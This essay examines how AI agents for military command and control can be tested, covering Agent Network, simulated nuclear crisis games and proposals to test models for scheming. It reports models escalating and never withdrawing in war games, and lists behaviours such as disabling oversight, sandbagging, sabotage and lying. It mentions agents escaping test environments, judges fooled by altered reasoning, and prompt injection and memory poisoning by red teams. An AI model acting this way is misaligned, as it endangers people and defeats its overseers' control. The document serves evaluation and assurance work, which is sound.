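Even afterwards, the outcome often doesn't show whether the advice was right. If the commander mobilises on the system's warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have deterred a real attack. Only the neighbour's leaders could say which, and they may not have decided whether to attack. Similarly, if a system helps a foreign ministry draft a warning to another government and that government backs down, the ministry may not know whether the warning was the reason.

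The system may also become less accurate once an opponent thinks it is worth deceiving. Secrecy makes it hard to learn from such failures, because companies keep their test results confidential and armed forces classify their field experience. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) criticise this combination for shielding AI from independent scrutiny. Armies rarely hear about each other's failures, whereas hospitals could read about those of the sepsis alarm in Michigan.

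Finally, no government would choose at random which real confrontations to handle with the system. Such a trial could lead to a mistaken mobilisation, which is what it was meant to help prevent.

### Developmental and operational testing

Defence organisations test new systems in two settings. Developmental testing, usually done while engineers are still building the system, shows under controlled conditions whether it meets its specification and where it fails. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it under conditions as close to real service as possible. For an AI system used by command staff, a developmental test might check whether it quotes intelligence reports correctly, while an operational test might check whether tired officers make better judgements with it when half their communications are down.

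Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, recommend that American defence and intelligence agencies use both developmental and operational testing for the most advanced AI models. Operational testing would begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes, then move gradually to more serious settings. If a model did something worrying, it would go back to developmental testing. Agencies would write down the results they expect beforehand and compare them with what they find.

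A staged rollout, in which a system must pass each stage before moving to the next, works well for a logistics tool. But for strategic uses, an exercise is the most serious setting available for testing, so the first test under real conditions comes in the first real crisis.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a programme that will need this kind of testing. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The programme builds on work by Palantir, whose software underpins the department's Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a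 newer company. The programme's first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use, but did not say in the announcement what the tests would measure or what result would stop the programme. It stressed speed more than any other benefit, and speed is also the easiest to measure.

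The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments on battle management raise a similar concern. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack From 10 Minutes* (Osborn, 2026) quotes a colonel saying that all the hypotheses turned out to be true. But he had described the hypotheses as questions such as whether AI was ready, and hardly any result could refute a hypothesis that broad. Getting options faster helps a commander only if the options are good and someone still has time to check them.

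The department wants units to share a common network instead of building separate tools. This could make it easier to keep complete logs and run the same tests everywhere. But if several commands' agents run on the same model, they could all misread a situation in the same way at the same time. Even counting the agents may be difficult. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites a defence intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the programme. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but called tracking how every one performs a major challenge.

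### How agents weaken established tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current methods can justify in systems like these. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test behind these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight. Most of the examples here are adapted from theirs.

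| What established tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main force are both "reassignments", but only one is dangerous |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally joins the network with its own agent and its own rules |
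| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small early differences grow, so two staffs with the same facts get different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory builds up while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent |
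| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Separate agents write sound plans for supplies and strikes that assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent makes recommendations faster than officers can check them |

Richard and colleagues analyse this as a problem with the assurance case, the structured argument for relying on a system. It needs claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two, and they think agents mainly weaken that argument. For example, the command staff's system may have ranked 500 practice cases well. That is still good evidence about the system as it was, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how the system will perform in the next crisis if it has since gained a new source and six months of memories.

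They think some narrower claims could be justified if the methods mature, such as the claim that the agent works in a single role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already limit their claims this way by listing the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. A list for military use is harder to write because an enemy will look for conditions that are not on it.

Testers can also judge the whole sequence of an agent's steps instead of its final answer, which would expose a sensible plan based on an invented report. Because these sequences are long, testers often use another language model to judge them, and that model needs testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

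Another option is software that checks each action against a fixed rule before the agent can carry it out. This could enforce "send nothing outside headquarters" but not "do not provoke the neighbour", because nobody can write the second as a precise rule.

Testers can also run the same case many times from the same starting memory to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. If the live system's behaviour later falls outside that range, they know something has changed. Staff can help find the cause by keeping a frozen copy of the approved version, giving it some of the same inputs as the live system, and comparing the answers.

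Groups of agents need to be tested as groups. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. They also report that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Adding an agent to a network is therefore a reason to test it again.

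Some of this evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field a system to remain open to revision. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry condition, and a named authority would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

Their analysis identifies a gap in reasoning but does not measure how often agents fail. They ran no experiments and chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. Classified test programmes may already do better. They also did not assess how to restore the last assumption in the table, human supervision, because that requires methods from human factors research. Yet human supervision is the main safeguard the department promises for Agent Network. A high approval rate would not show that supervision works, because officers, like pharmacists, may have stopped checking carefully.

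### Simulated crises

Researchers can test models in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, both now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are old. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. In the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark (2025), models instead choose among responses to fixed diplomatic scenarios, which makes the test easy to repeat but means there is no opponent who reacts.

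In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, with no numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

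Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended. The counts below exclude games that models played against themselves. They are calculated from the percentages and head-to-head results that Payne reports.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

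The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 is striking, but it rests on few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits as uneven as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The two results are also not independent, because six of the games were between these two models. Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

How the models behaved matters more to a command staff than which one won. Payne reports that no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but happened. One model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

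### Does a model's play predict its advice?

Playing a leader is a different task from advising one. In Payne's game, the model had to choose an action, whereas the command staff's system ranks explanations and leaves the choice to people. Bluffing an opponent in the game is also not evidence that a model would mislead its own side, since bluffing is a normal part of such games. The game may still be relevant because both tasks depend on reading an opponent's intentions, so a model that interprets every move as hostile might do the same in an intelligence summary. The staff can test this by giving the model the same crisis twice, once as a player and once as an adviser, and comparing its assessments.

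The game may also encourage escalation. Every contest had a winner, while many real crises end in compromise. If experienced officers played under the same rules and escalated as often as the models, the rules would be the more likely cause. Payne says simulation is useful only when researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is valuable for this reason, though it covered one scenario and older models.

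Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are in a game. OpenAI's study of warnings found that detecting a test can make a model look worse than it is, so the staff cannot assume that real behaviour would be more or less dangerous than behaviour in the game.

These studies are too artificial to estimate how often a model would recommend escalation to a real staff. They are much more useful for finding which details of a request might change the model's advice. Payne found that framing mattered, as did Lamparth and colleagues, and an officer who adds "we need an answer by six o'clock" is changing the frame. A staff can easily check for this by running matched cases that differ only in the deadline, the order of the reports or the name of the country.

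### Frontier-model tests or defence assurance?

People who want to test military AI disagree about where the tests should come from. Pistillo and Stix draw on Apollo Research's experience of testing for scheming. They want agencies to test models for behaviors such as disabling oversight, underperforming on purpose, sabotaging tasks, gaining access to restricted tools and lying about what they have done. Agencies would also attack their own controls to see whether those controls could contain a model that behaved this way. Pistillo and Stix add that a model can follow its developer's rules and still conflict with a government user, for example by secretly reporting conduct that those rules forbid. Apollo runs tests of this kind, so it stands to gain if agencies adopt them.

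Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, had argued six months earlier that AI companies were replacing established safety engineering with weaker methods under the same names. A safety case traditionally argues that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for a way of setting safety targets, which should be set before the safety case is made. Red teaming in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, often without reference to any particular use. Khlaaf and West compare general capability tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle. Aviation regulators never do this, because they approve a particular design against particular requirements.

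Khlaaf and West's deeper objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both. Their example of a proper threshold is safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

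| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Clean independent trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

If the command staff's system had ranked the explanations correctly in 30 past crises, it would only just qualify for the lowest level. Khlaaf and West are right that a threshold should be set before testing, but nobody could collect enough cases of strategic advice to meet a strict threshold. Their position therefore implies that a staff should not rely on such a system for anything that needs a high level of assurance.

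They are less convincing when they dismiss as speculative the worry that models will undermine their overseers. In 2026 agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, so any list of hazards for a military agent now has to include this one. Pistillo and Stix's tests would help measure it, but they concede that no existing evaluation can positively show a model to be reliable. They compare their tests to a background check, which an officer could pass and still be bad at reading intelligence.

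An agency could therefore use both approaches, making the tests for scheming one part of an assurance case for a specific use. Someone would still have to set the threshold, and Pistillo and Stix leave that to the agencies, which also want the system. A legislature could limit the kinds of decision a system may influence, and it would not need to see classified details of how the system works to do so.

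Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. A staff deciding whether to adopt a system still has to compare it with its current process. But even if the system made fewer mistakes than the average officer, copies of it in ten headquarters could all make the same mistake at once.

### A command staff's system, step by step

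Suppose a command staff is considering a system that ranks explanations for a neighbour's troop movements. The staff first writes a statement of what the system may be used for. It may read named sources about that neighbour, list possible explanations and cite the reports that support each one. It may not send messages, direct sensors or recommend the use of force. The statement also defines failures, such as citing a report that doesn't exist or omitting an explanation that the evidence supports. An authority outside the staff decides how many failures of each kind are tolerable. Nobody can know whether the next crisis will fall within the uses described, so the staff also needs a rule for switching the system off if the crisis falls outside them.

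Developmental tests can use past crises, but the model's training data probably includes how they ended. Testers should change the names and details, or write new cases, and run each one many times. Historians still disagree about some of the correct answers. As a result, many of these tests can measure only whether the system is consistent and honest about its evidence.

The next step is to test the system with real staff, because officers and a model together may do worse than either alone. The organisers randomly choose which officers get the system and plant some wrong rankings in its output. If 5 rankings in 100 are wrong and officers accept 97, they have accepted at least two wrong ones. The organisers should also time the checking. If the system produces 40 assessments an hour and each takes five minutes to check, the staff needs four officers who do nothing else. Such tests do not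 show how the same officers would behave if they had not slept for three nights and believed that a war might be starting.

In adversarial testing, a red team plays the neighbour's intelligence service. It plants false reports, hides instructions in documents the system will read and tries to corrupt the system's memory. It should also stage misleading movements that human analysts would see, since an opponent may want to fool both the analysts and the system. A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the team had a good chance of succeeding, and the staff cannot estimate a foreign service's chance of success when its methods are secret.

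The staff can then use exercises to run the system in a form of shadow mode. The system reads everything the officers read, but only the umpires see its rankings until the exercise is over. War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) also recommends using agents in exercises, but to speed up adoption. Two of its three authors are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Defense Department. Later exercises can compare staffs with and without the system. If five of six staffs with it judged the situation correctly and only two of six without it did, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the system made no difference.

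The staff can also run the system silently on real movements in peacetime, which provides many more cases but mostly easy ones. If the neighbour moves troops 200 times a year and every movement is an exercise or a rotation, a system that always answered "exercise or rotation" would have a perfect record, even though it would miss preparations for an attack.

If the results are good enough, the system goes into use with restricted authority. US Army Cyber Command has taken a similar approach to the agents on army networks. Its commander said in October that people check all of the agents' work for now and that the command will gradually give the agents more autonomy as they prove themselves (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). An agent needs to meet set criteria before each increase in autonomy, or people may come to trust it just because they are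 used to it. Network defence also gives faster feedback than advice in a crisis.

The War on the Rocks essay opens with an imagined scene that shows why AI agents' authority needs limits. One agent notices that commodity prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. A second agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but within minutes a third alerts human planners and prompts other systems to begin national countermeasures. The essay presents this as a success, although nobody had time to ask whether the resemblance meant anything.

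A system that is only permitted to write lists can still influence decisions, because a commander who sees "attack" at the top of a list may find it hard to put out of mind. Officers should therefore record their own ranking before they see the system's. With that rule, the evidence from these steps could justify a tool that adds options the officers had missed, but not one whose ranking would be the main reason to mobilise.

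The staff also needs a way to work without AI, because an enemy may cut its communications or the supplier may withdraw the model. It should regularly run whole exercises with the system switched off. The War on the Rocks essay envisages smaller staffs, which would make working without AI harder because the officers whose posts were cut would not be there to take over. Nobody yet knows how fast analysts lose their skill when a system does most of the first reading.

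After each update, the staff repeats the tests that the change could affect. Updates include new sources, tools and connected agents, as well as a large accumulation of memory. Changes in the opponent are harder to handle, because nobody announces them. If the neighbour starts moving its troops at night or hiding its fuel trains, the old results may no longer apply even though the software is the same. The staff can give each result an expiry date, but it has to guess how long the neighbour's habits will last.
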